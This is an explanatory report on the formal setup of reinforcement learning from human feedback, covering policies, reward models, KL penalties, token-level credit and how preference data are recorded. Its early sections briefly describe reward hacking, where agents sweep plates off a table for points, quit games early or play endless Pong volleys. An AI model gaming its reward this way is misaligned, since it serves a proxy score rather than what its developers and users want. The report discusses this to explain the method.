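# The formal problem setup of reinforcement learning from human feedback: policies, reward functions and preference data

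## The problem RLHF addresses and the objects it uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a machine-learning system towards a goal that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula. Developers ask people to judge the system's outputs, most often by picking the better of two. They fit a numerical score to those judgements and train the system to produce outputs with high scores. The method became widely known through chatbots. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT.

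Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that grades what the system has just done. In the standard problem, someone has already written the program that computes this number. RLHF addresses the case where no one has, usually because no one knows how.

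### Why anyone would learn a reward

In Pong, the on-screen score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of tasks with no such ready-made reward, a robot cleaning a table and a robot scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which function. A designer can write a rough substitute, such as one point for each object that leaves the table, but the robot could then earn points by sweeping the plates onto the floor. This kind of failure is usually called reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists real cases, including agents that accumulated intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

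Demonstrations can also substitute for the missing formula. If a person can demonstrate the task, a system can copy the behaviour or infer a reward that would explain it. But many people who could not do a backflip or write a good legal brief can tell a good one from a bad one. Copying also tends to limit the learner to roughly the demonstrator's level. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add that, for language models, qualities such as tone, politeness and harmlessness rarely have a single correct answer that an annotator could write out, whereas choosing between two candidate answers is often easy. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons between short clips of its movements. The comparisons took less than an hour of work.

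Training may take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to grade in full. Christiano and colleagues therefore fitted a reward model, a second neural network, to the human comparisons and used its output as the reward. Their contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison and saw less than 1% of the agent's interactions. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agent close to the performance of one trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder, and in Qbert an agent trained on 5,500 human comparisons never got past the first level.

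### Why comparisons and not scores

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores. Later studies comparing the two formats mostly agree. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the same experts judged the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. Their Kendall's W, a 0-to-1 measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.795 with comparisons and 0.697 with ratings from 1 to 5, and the gap remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed machine-written legal work produced at three deliberately different levels of quality. Rankings built from comparisons correlated with the intended order at 0.908, against 0.150 for scores on a detailed marking scheme, and took less than half the time. The difference was much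 smaller for individual judgements, at 0.669 against 0.542.

In machine translation, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found comparisons and five-point ratings about equally reliable, and the ratings easier to learn from. A follow-up, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), reported agreement between raters of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, after filtering out unreliable data. The advantage of comparisons therefore depends on the task. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a set of comparisons yields a ranking in arbitrary units, so a score of 4 has no fixed meaning.

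Comparisons are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent where they had first called one response much better (73.9%) than where they had called it slightly better (58.6%). Any formula that links scores to choices therefore has to use probabilities, and it makes sense for those probabilities to move further from 50% as the gap in quality widens.

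### The basic definitions

A policy is a rule for acting, expressed as probabilities: π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A reward function r(s, a) attaches a number to that action in that state. A run of the policy leaves behind a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions, and the return of the trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less:

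R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Chance enters through the policy and usually through the environment too, so the learner maximises an average over trajectories, the expected return:

J(π) = E_{τ∼π} [ R(τ) ]

In the usual language-model setting the state is a prompt x, the action is a complete response y, and the episode then stops. The sum has one term and no discounting, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and the expected return shrinks to the average reward of a response:

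J(π) = E_{x∼ρ, y∼π(·|x)} [ r(x, y) ]

Here ρ is the prompt distribution. One can also treat each token as a separate action, which the next section discusses.

The policy itself is an autoregressive language model. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

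π_θ(y|x) = ∏_{t=1}^{T} π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

The subscript θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. If a three-token response has token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.18.

The log-likelihood measures how probable a model makes the data that somebody actually observed. For independent observations z_1, …, z_n it is

ℓ(θ) = Σ_i log p_θ(z_i)

and maximum-likelihood fitting means choosing the parameters that make it as large as possible. With natural logarithms, an observation to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds −0.105 to the total, and one to which it gave 0.1 adds −2.303, so confident mistakes are expensive.

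The logistic function turns any number into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function equals 0.5 at zero, about 0.88 at 2 and about 0.12 at −2. In RLHF, its input is the difference between two rewards.

Last comes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions, which measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy on a given prompt:

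KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order in which they are compared. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 while the new policy gives each 0.5. The divergence of the new policy from the reference is then about 0.51, and the divergence of the reference from the new policy is about 0.37.

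### The chain in five lines

With these pieces the whole method fits in five lines.

1. Sample responses: x ∼ ρ, and y_1, y_2 ∼ μ(·|x)
2. Collect comparisons: D = {(x, y_w, y_l)}, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other one
3. Assume a choice model: P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ( r*(x, y_1) − r*(x, y_2) )
4. Fit the reward model: choose φ to maximise Σ_D log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) )
5. Train the policy: choose θ to maximise E_{x∼ρ, y∼π_θ(·|x)} [ r_φ(x, y) ] − β E_{x∼ρ} [ KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ]

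The sampling policy μ is the model or models that generated the responses people compared. The symbol ≻ means "preferred to". The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, usually after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good example responses. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises departures from π_ref.

Only line 3 makes an assumption about people. It is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952 and which a later section derives. Given that assumption, line 4 is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation. In line 5, the reward model replaces people and scores every new response, including kinds of response that nobody compared. Kaufmann and colleagues point out a mismatch between these last two steps. Line 4 trains r_φ to predict comparisons, while line 5 uses it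 to guide a policy, and a model that predicts comparisons well can still produce a poor policy.

Developers can run the chain once on a fixed dataset or repeat it as they collect new comparisons. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call these offline and online RLHF in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. In each online round, the current policy generates two responses to a new prompt, a person or another judge compares them, and the developers add the result to the dataset, refit the reward function and retrain the policy.

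### Three things called "the reward"

Much confusion about RLHF comes from using one word for three things: what people want, the latent reward r*, and the fitted reward r_φ.

What people want may not be a number, and it may not be visible in the outputs they compare. The standard simulated robotics tasks include a penalty for large torques, the twisting forces at the robot's joints. Torque can't be seen in a video clip, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from their versions. An engineer who cared about torque could not have conveyed that preference by comparing clips, no matter how many.

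The latent reward r* is the score assumed in line 3 to underlie people's choices. Nobody observes it, and it exists only insofar as the choice model is right. Chen and colleagues call it the "ground truth reward function", which is a convenient term in a proof. Kaufmann and colleagues more carefully describe it as a surrogate that is tacitly assumed to have the same best policy as the true reward.

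The fitted reward r_φ is a neural network with errors of its own, and it is the only one of the three that the training in line 5 uses. Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model for Pong only to comparisons from the beginning of training, and it captured just part of the true reward. The resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long repeating volleys. A rise in r_φ during training is therefore not enough to show that r* has also risen, or that the policy is closer to what people wanted, without separate evidence.

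### The running example

All the worked calculations that follow use one invented example. The only prompt is to explain to a ten-year-old why the sea has tides, and the model can give only three responses. Response A is clear and correct, B is correct but too technical, and C is vague.

| Response | Latent reward r* | Reference probability π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 |

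The reference policy gives its highest probability to the middling response and its lowest to the best one, so training can improve it. The table can show r* only because the example is made up. A real developer would see only comparisons between A, B and C, and would have to estimate r* from them.

### Where the method came from and where it is used now

Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues introduced independently in 2011. Earlier systems such as TAMER (2009) had learned from a person's direct approval or disapproval rather than from comparisons. The first preference-based experiments were small. Akrour's group used continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom and rewards built from hand-coded features. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the same basic approach to Atari games and to simulated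 robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, still under the older name. The name RLHF caught on only in the following years, as Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models (2019), Stiennon and colleagues to summarisation (2020), and Ouyang and colleagues to following instructions, with InstructGPT (2022).

In 2022 RLHF was the main part of a three-step recipe, but by 2026 it is one stage or ingredient among several. Much of the reinforcement learning now uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether the mathematical answer matches or the code passes its tests. The result of that check replaces r_φ in line 5, and the policy objective keeps its form. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why this is preferable where possible. Every training prompt had an unambiguous automatic check, so there was no need for a reward model whose noise might dominate training.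 *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes supervised fine-tuning, then verifiable rewards, then distillation from several specialist models into one. Learned rewards are still used where no program can check the response, which *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this stage of training, says is the case for most open-ended helpfulness. Combining the two kinds of reward is common. Lambert describes how DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, finished its training on both automatic checks and preference-based reward models, and Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, rank responses first by correctness and then by a learned preference score. RLHF can also be done without collecting new human labels. The released model in *Rufus-Air* (2026) comes out of a stage that its developers call RLHF, but they collected no new labels for it and used an existing open reward model. According to Lambert,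 it is not public how much of the preference data behind the latest leading models comes from people and how much from other AI systems.

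## The policy: one whole response or a sequence of tokens

The expected return applies equally to a robot that makes thousands of small movements and a chatbot that writes a single answer. For a language model, an action can be defined as the whole response or a single token, and researchers often switch between the two within one paper. With one prompt and one answer, both definitions give the same objective, though they suit different training methods. The whole-response definition doesn't work in conversations and tasks with tools, where other people and programs write part of the text.

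### The general decision problem

The standard model of decisions over several steps is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution ρ₀ over starting states, a transition rule P(s′|s, a), a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ. The transition rule gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Lambert writes the probability of a trajectory as the product of every chance event in it:

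p_π(τ) = ρ₀(s₀) ∏_{t=0}^{T−1} π(a_t|s_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

The policy contributes the π factors, and the environment contributes ρ₀ and the P factors. Training changes only the π factors. In Lambert's example, a thermostat learns to hold a room at 70°F. The policy determines when the heater switches on, and the transition rule is the physics of how the room warms and cools.

### The response as one action

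In the response-level form used so far, a complete response y to the prompt x is the whole episode, and the trajectory has probability ρ(x) π_θ(y|x). Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The player sees some context, pulls one arm and collects one payout. Because the payout is hidden in RLHF, Kaufmann and colleagues relate RLHF to the "dueling bandit", where the learner tries two arms and sees only which one won.

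The number of arms, or possible responses, is enormous. In one task from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), a model wrote 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^113 responses to each prompt. Training is feasible because the policy starts as a competent language model. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a model concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step.

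### The token as one action

In the token-level form, the model acts once per token. Here y_t is the t-th token of a single response, and t runs from 1 to T:

- State: s_t = (x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})
- Action: a_t = y_t
- Transition: s_{t+1} = (x, y_1, …, y_t), with probability 1
- Reward: 0 for every token before the last, then r(x, y)
- Discount factor: γ = 1

The transition is deterministic because the next state is the old text with the new token appended. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token, which counts as part of y, or reaches a length limit. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) treated each token as a time step, but its reward model scored only complete summaries.

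The two forms have the same expected reward, and the proof takes three steps.

1. Every transition has probability 1, so the probability of a trajectory is ρ(x) ∏_t π_θ(y_t|s_t). The product over tokens is π_θ(y|x), by the definition of an autoregressive model.
2. All rewards but the last are zero and nothing is discounted, so the return is r(x, y).
3. Each response corresponds to exactly one trajectory. Summing probability times return over trajectories therefore gives the same total as summing over responses:

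J_token(θ) = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y π_θ(y|x) r(x, y) = J_response(θ)

The equality holds for every θ, so the two forms also share their gradient and their best policy.

We can check this on the running example by shortening each explanation of the tides to two tokens. Response A becomes "Moon pulls", B becomes "Gravitational gradients" and C becomes "Moon magic". Suppose the reference policy begins with "Moon" or "Gravitational" with probability 0.5 each. After "Moon" it generates "pulls" with probability 0.4 and "magic" with probability 0.6, and after "Gravitational" it always generates "gradients". Multiplying the token probabilities gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, as before. At the response level, the expected reward is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.9. At the token level, the expected reward after "Moon" is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and after "Gravitational" it is 1. Averaging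 over the first token gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.9.

The proof depends on γ being 1. With γ = 0.99, a 100-token response would keep 37% of its reward and a 300-token response 5%, so the policy would learn to write short responses whether or not raters preferred them.

### What the token view adds

The token-level form lets us ask which part of a response led to the reward. This problem is called credit assignment, and the main tool for it is the value function V(s), the expected future reward from state s under the current policy. A token's advantage is the expected reward after choosing it minus the value of the state before it.

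In the example, V(x) = 0.9. Suppose the model writes A, which earns 2. A response-level method subtracts the average of 0.9 from 2 and gives both tokens a credit of 1.1. The token-level advantages are 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 for "Moon" and 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 for "pulls". These add up to 1.1, but all the positive credit goes to "pulls", the token that raised the expected reward. The response-level method gives "Moon" a credit of 1.1 when "pulls" follows and −0.9 when "magic" follows. Over many samples, this averages to the same advantage, 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × (−0.9) = −0.1, but the method needs more samples to estimate it.

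V is unknown, so proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that most early RLHF work used, trains a second network to estimate it, and errors in the estimate bias the training. A setting, λ, controls how far PPO relies on that network. At λ = 0 it credits "Moon" using only the estimated values before and after the token (−0.1 if they are exact). At λ = 1 it waits for the actual reward (1.1 when the response is A). When Ahmadian and colleagues varied λ on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward fell steadily as λ decreased from 1. Vanilla policy gradient, a simpler method that still treats each token as an action but always waits for the actual reward, beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their models and datasets. They also tried treating the whole response as one action, using REINFORCE, a much older algorithm that raises or lowers the probability of a response according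 to its reward. This preserved performance and made learning much faster.

That is good evidence that token-level values are often not worth estimating in single-answer RLHF, but it does not apply to every setting. Ahmadian and colleagues write that accepting some bias is a reasonable trade in a highly random environment, and the only randomness in theirs came from the policy's own sampling.

The token-level form also allows a reward at every step. These rewards do not widen the range of possible goals, because a response fixes its whole trajectory and its token rewards can be added into one score. They only give the learner information sooner. In standard RLHF, the only reward before the last token is a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Many implementations mix the token-level and whole-response views. According to Lambert, programs based on GRPO (group relative policy optimisation,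 which scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt) often give the whole response one advantage and apply a separate penalty to each token.

### Reading a response-level model token by token

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons of whole responses, without a separate reward model. It replaces the fitted reward with the score β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model trained this way also learns something about individual tokens.

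The score splits into one term per token because both probabilities are products. Rafailov and colleagues worked out what each term means when the policy, written π*, is the best one for the KL-penalised objective:

β log [π*(y_t|s_t) / π_ref(y_t|s_t)] = r(s_t, y_t) + V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t)

V*(s) is the highest expected future reward from state s after subtracting the KL penalty, and it is zero once the response is finished. The right-hand side is therefore an advantage. When these advantages are summed over a response to prompt x, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus V*(x). Two responses to the same prompt share V*(x), so it cancels when they are compared. The usual DPO loss on whole responses therefore fits a token-level model unchanged.

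The running example shows the effect. With β = 1 and the reward only on the last token, V* is 1.14 at the prompt, 1.27 after "Moon" and 1 after "Gravitational". The terms are:

| Response | First token | Second token | Sum | Reward − V*(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Moon pulls" | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 2 − 1.14 |
| B: "Gravitational gradients" | −0.14 | 0 | −0.14 | 1 − 1.14 |
| C: "Moon magic" | 0.13 | −1.27 | −1.14 | 0 − 1.14 |

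The first tokens get credit although they carry no reward of their own, and how much they get depends on which policy will finish the sentence. "Moon" has gone from slightly bad (−0.1) to slightly good (0.13) because the optimal policy follows it with "pulls" 83% of the time instead of 40%.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for any per-token reward, some score of this form implies the same preferences and the same optimal policy. They also show that any language model is optimal for some per-token reward, though that reward need not be the one people want.

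Rafailov and colleagues' direct evidence for credit assignment is a handful of examples. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The model's token scores changed mainly at the two errors. In a separate test on 256 prompts with GPT-4 as judge, they searched over five candidate continuations at a time for the most probable summary, and the win rate rose by 10–15%. Wider searches produced much longer summaries and lower win rates. The theory establishes that whole-response comparisons can yield token-level credit, but Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that larger experiments are needed to show how accurately they do so at scale.

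### When someone else writes part of the text

In a conversation, the user replies between the model's turns. Write x_h for the user's message at turn h, y_h for the model's reply, and s_h for the conversation up to and including x_h. The probability of a conversation of H turns is then

ρ(x_1) ∏_{h=1}^{H} π_θ(y_h|s_h) P(x_{h+1}|s_h, y_h)

where the last x is whatever the user says or does at the end. The P factors are no longer 1, and nobody can write them down, because they describe how users react. A tool that returns search results or runs code plays the same part. The policy can no longer produce an episode by itself, and this is where the single-action form fails.

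Treating each turn as a separate bandit problem, with the conversation so far as the prompt, ignores the effect of a reply on later turns. Suppose the model can explain the tides at once, for a reward of 1, or first ask what the child already knows. If the child answers, which happens with probability 0.8, the model gives a better explanation and the total reward is 2. Otherwise the child loses interest and the reward is 0. Asking has an expected reward of 1.6, so it is the better choice. If only the transition probabilities P change, so that the child answers with probability 0.4, the expected reward of asking falls to 0.8 and explaining at once is better.

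Shani, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, collect preferences between whole conversations. An initial context c fixes the task, the model and its environment take H turns, and the judge compares two final states, each containing a full conversation. The probability that the judge prefers the first is P(s_{H+1} ≻ s′_{H+1} | c). Single-turn RLHF is the special case H = 1, and the token-level form is the special case where each turn is one token and the environment adds nothing.

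They tested this on simulated lessons between a teacher model and a student model, with Google's Gemini Ultra as the judge. One teacher learned from comparisons of complete lessons. Another learned from comparisons of single replies, which the judge was asked to rate by their effect on the lesson. Gemini preferred the first teacher's lessons 55% of the time at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion. The students and the judge were both language models, so the result supports the formulation but doesn't show how human learners would respond.

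Wu, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Step Alignment as Markov Games*, instead have the judge compare the two conversations so far after every step, which can be a token, a stage of reasoning or a turn. They argue that this shows the learner which steps were good. Shani and colleagues object that a rater often can't tell whether a clarifying question was wise before seeing what came of it. The objection is strong for conversations like the one about tides, but weaker for a mathematical argument, where later steps don't change whether an earlier one is correct.

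A third approach returns to the single-turn form by changing the reward. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) let the current policy π talk to users, record how each conversation turned out, and fit a function Q^π(s, y) that predicts the final outcome of giving reply y in conversation s. They then run ordinary single-turn training with Q^π as the reward model. In the tides example, Q^π would give the question 1.6 with the patient child, so even a method that considers only one turn would choose it. They prove that if the new policy's replies score at least as well as the old policy's on Q^π in every state, the new policy does at least as well over whole conversations. Because the estimate is reliable only for replies that the old policy tried, the method alternates between collecting data and retraining. It outperformed single-turn and multi-turn baselines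 in six simulated negotiation tasks.

Researchers often model agents that use tools as seeing only part of the situation, such as one web page but not the site's database. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls preference-based training a "degenerate" one-step MDP and describes agents with a partially observable MDP, in which the model sees only an observation produced by the state. One observation may leave out something important from earlier, so the policy in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) depends on the full history of observations and actions.

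Training still works token by token, but only on the model's own tokens. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which messages from a simulated user and outputs from tools stay in the text that the model reads but don't count toward the training loss. This is because those tokens belong to the P factors in the trajectory formula, which do not contain θ.

The inserted text also makes values harder to estimate. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Turn-PPO* that the state usually grows by one token but sometimes by a whole page of tool output, and a network that estimates values at every token has to handle both. They treated each turn as a single action and estimated values once per turn. On a simulated shopping site and a box-pushing puzzle, GRPO often collapsed during training, PPO was more stable, and turn-level PPO did best. Learned values were useful here, although Ahmadian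 and colleagues found them unnecessary for single answers. *RTPO* (2026) keeps both the turn and token levels, with one decision process for choosing what to do in a turn and another for writing its tokens.

### Four policies that are easy to confuse

In RLHF, the symbol π can stand for models in four different roles. The trained policy π_θ changes during training. The initial policy is π_θ before the first update. The reference policy π_ref is the fixed model in the KL penalty. The sampling policy μ generated the responses that people compared.

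One model can serve several of these roles. Ziegler and colleagues started from a single language model, which they called ρ (elsewhere, ρ usually means the prompt distribution). Their offline experiments used only comparisons of samples from that model, while their online experiments added comparisons of samples from the policy as it trained.

| Role | Offline version | Online version |
|---|---|---|
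| Trained | π | π |
| Initial | ρ | ρ |
| Reference | ρ | ρ |
| Sampling | ρ | ρ at first, then the current π |

The difference in the last row mattered for summaries of Reddit posts, where raters preferred the online version's output 71% of the time. When the task was to continue a text in a positive tone, they were evenly split.

PPO uses another model, π_old, a recent copy of π_θ that generates the responses for the next few updates. Ahmadian and colleagues warn that π_old is not π_ref. It is also different from μ, because the reward model scores π_old's responses and people don't have to see them.

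The reference policy π_ref and the sampling policy μ are the pair most often merged. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) is unusual in giving them separate symbols. The distinction matters for what the KL penalty can do. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly to keep the policy among responses that the reward model could score reliably. That works when π_ref resembles μ, as it did in their offline version. Suppose instead that the comparisons about tides came from an older model that never produced response A. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.2, so the penalty does little to discourage it, but A's fitted reward is a guess because A was never compared with anything.

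## Preference data: what is collected and how it is recorded

A reward model can learn only from the responses that somebody compared and the part of each judgement that the developers recorded. A person comparing two explanations of the tides may find A much clearer than B, B accurate but dull, and both too long. The training data often record only that the person preferred A.

### Record formats

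Suppose a labeller thinks that A is much better than B, and B slightly better than C. Developers could store this in several ways.

| Format | Stored record | Lost information |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with a label distribution | (A, B, (1, 0)), or (½, ½) for a tie | How much better A is |
| Best of several | (x, A, B, C, "A") | The order of B and C |
| Ranking | (x, A ≻ B ≻ C) | The sizes of the gaps |
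| Winner–loser triple | (x, A, B) | Ties, the size of the gap, the order on the screen |
| Graded comparison | (x, A, B, "A much better") | What this labeller means by "much" |
| Single ratings | (x, A, 5), (x, B, 3), (x, C, 3) | Small differences, here between B and C |

Christiano and colleagues used the first format. Each triple held two video clips, which they called trajectory segments, and a probability distribution over the two. They wrote this distribution as μ, which this report uses for the sampling policy. A clear choice put all the probability on the preferred clip, and a tie put half on each. When a labeller could not compare two clips, the researchers dropped the pair, so the reward model never learned which situations people found impossible to judge. The two clips usually began in different states, which made the choices harder to interpret, because one robot may have started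 in a better position. Language-model comparisons mostly avoid this problem by giving both responses the same prompt.

Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to choose the best of four responses, so that they had to read the prompt only once for several comparisons. This choice settles only the three pairs that include the winner, out of six possible pairs. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses settles all K(K−1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

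Developers usually convert such data into winner–loser triples (x, y_w, y_l) before training. Liu, Shi and Sun give an example from the public dataset PRISM in which the prompt is a question about who the South African president is. The losing response is "Jacob Zuma", and the winning one gives Cyril Ramaphosa's name with advice to check for recent changes. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that every response to a prompt may be wrong, in which case the winner is only the least bad.

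The triple also omits the order in which the labeller saw the responses, so triples alone can't show whether the first or second response wins more often. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, kept the order and found that the second response won 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Labellers may favour what they read last, or stronger models may have happened to write more of the second responses.

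Graded comparisons record some information about the strength of a preference. Wang and colleagues used a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero because they wanted labellers to look for small differences instead of choosing a tie. Averaging several people's labels still produced ties. For example, labels of −1, −1 and 1 average to −0.33, which rounds to 0. In total, 22% of the samples were rounded to 0 and were useless for training. Many projects collect grades and then reduce them to a winner and a loser. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested whether information about strength helps a reward model. Using agreement among four labellers as a measure of strength raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 3 percentage points. Using the labellers' response time instead did not help.

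A single rating has the form (x, y, score). *HelpSteer2* (2024) contains ratings from 0 to 4 for 21,362 responses, two for each prompt. Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by declaring the higher-scoring response the winner, but this fails when the scores are equal. Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons for these responses, and labellers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. The thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in a chatbot is simpler still, and records only whether one response was judged good or bad.

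Some datasets contain preferences inferred from people's behavior rather than stated by annotators. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses for training, has 385,000 labels based on Reddit votes. The dataset's creators treated a comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but received a higher score. The timing condition matters because older comments have had longer to collect votes.

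### The dataset as a sample

Each comparison is the result of four random draws:

1. A prompt: x ∼ ρ
2. A pair of responses: (y_1, y_2) ∼ μ(·|x)
3. A labeller: h ∼ P_H, where P_H is the distribution of people doing the work
4. A label: z = 1 with probability P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x, h), and z = 0 otherwise

The probability of the whole record is the product

ρ(x) μ(y_1, y_2|x) P_H(h) P(z | x, y_1, y_2, h)

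Only the last factor depends on the reward. Maximum-likelihood fitting can therefore ignore the other three, but they determine which comparisons the dataset contains.

In the running example, suppose μ equals π_ref, so that A, B and C have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the two responses are independent draws. The probability of getting A and B, in either order, is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. With the choice model from line 3 of the chain, 1,000 draws would give on average:

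| Pair | Number of draws | Expected wins |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 200 | A 146, B 54 |
| A and C | 120 | A 106, C 14 |
| B and C | 300 | B 219, C 81 |
| The same response twice | 380 | None |

The most common useful comparison is between the two worse responses, although training is meant to produce more of A. Long responses are rarely identical, but they are often similar in ways that matter. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred responses to express. Language models' responses varied much less. When the researchers drew four responses independently from one model, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a response expressing traditional values. This rose to 60% when they asked for four responses representing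 diverse values in a single request. With the single request, μ is a joint distribution in which one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely.

Zhang and colleagues then had an AI judge label both kinds of data according to particular values. Models fine-tuned on the independent samples beat the original model about half the time, no better than chance, while those trained on the varied samples won around 70–90% of the time. The same judge scored the results, so they are evidence that μ limits what a model can learn, but they don't measure how satisfied people would be.

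The number of labellers matters separately from the number of labels. Suppose half the population always prefers A to B and the other half always prefers B. The estimated share who prefer A has a standard error of about 16 percentage points with ten randomly chosen labellers and 1.6 points with 1,000. Asking the same people again never reduces this error. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general bound on the gap between prediction error on the training data and on the whole population. As each labeller labels more examples, the bound levels off above zero. It goes to zero only as the number of labellers grows. For a fixed budget, the bound is lowest when the labeller is drawn at random again for each label.

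A label may also depend on the rater's circumstances. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) report that available datasets often include timestamps, identify the rater less reliably, and usually lack information on workload, breaks and what the rater saw earlier. They suggest that sustained stress could push many raters' choices in the same direction, in which case collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the bias. They propose ways to test this hypothesis but have not measured the effect.

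### Why pairs from one ranking are not independent

A ranking of A, B and C yields three comparisons, but they contain less information than three collected separately, because once the labeller has put A above B and B above C, A must be above C. Separate comparisons can contradict each other. If the choice model holds and each answer is independent, the probability of the cycle A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A is 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.064. The reverse cycle is equally likely, so about 13% of such triplets would be circular.

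The difference between ranking K responses and comparing every pair independently grows with K. Nine responses form 36 pairs, so independent comparisons could produce 2^36, or about 69 billion, patterns of answers. Only 9! = 362,880 rankings are possible, so a ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information instead of 36. The pairs also share a prompt, a labeller and a set of responses. If the labeller misreads one response, all eight comparisons involving it may be wrong.

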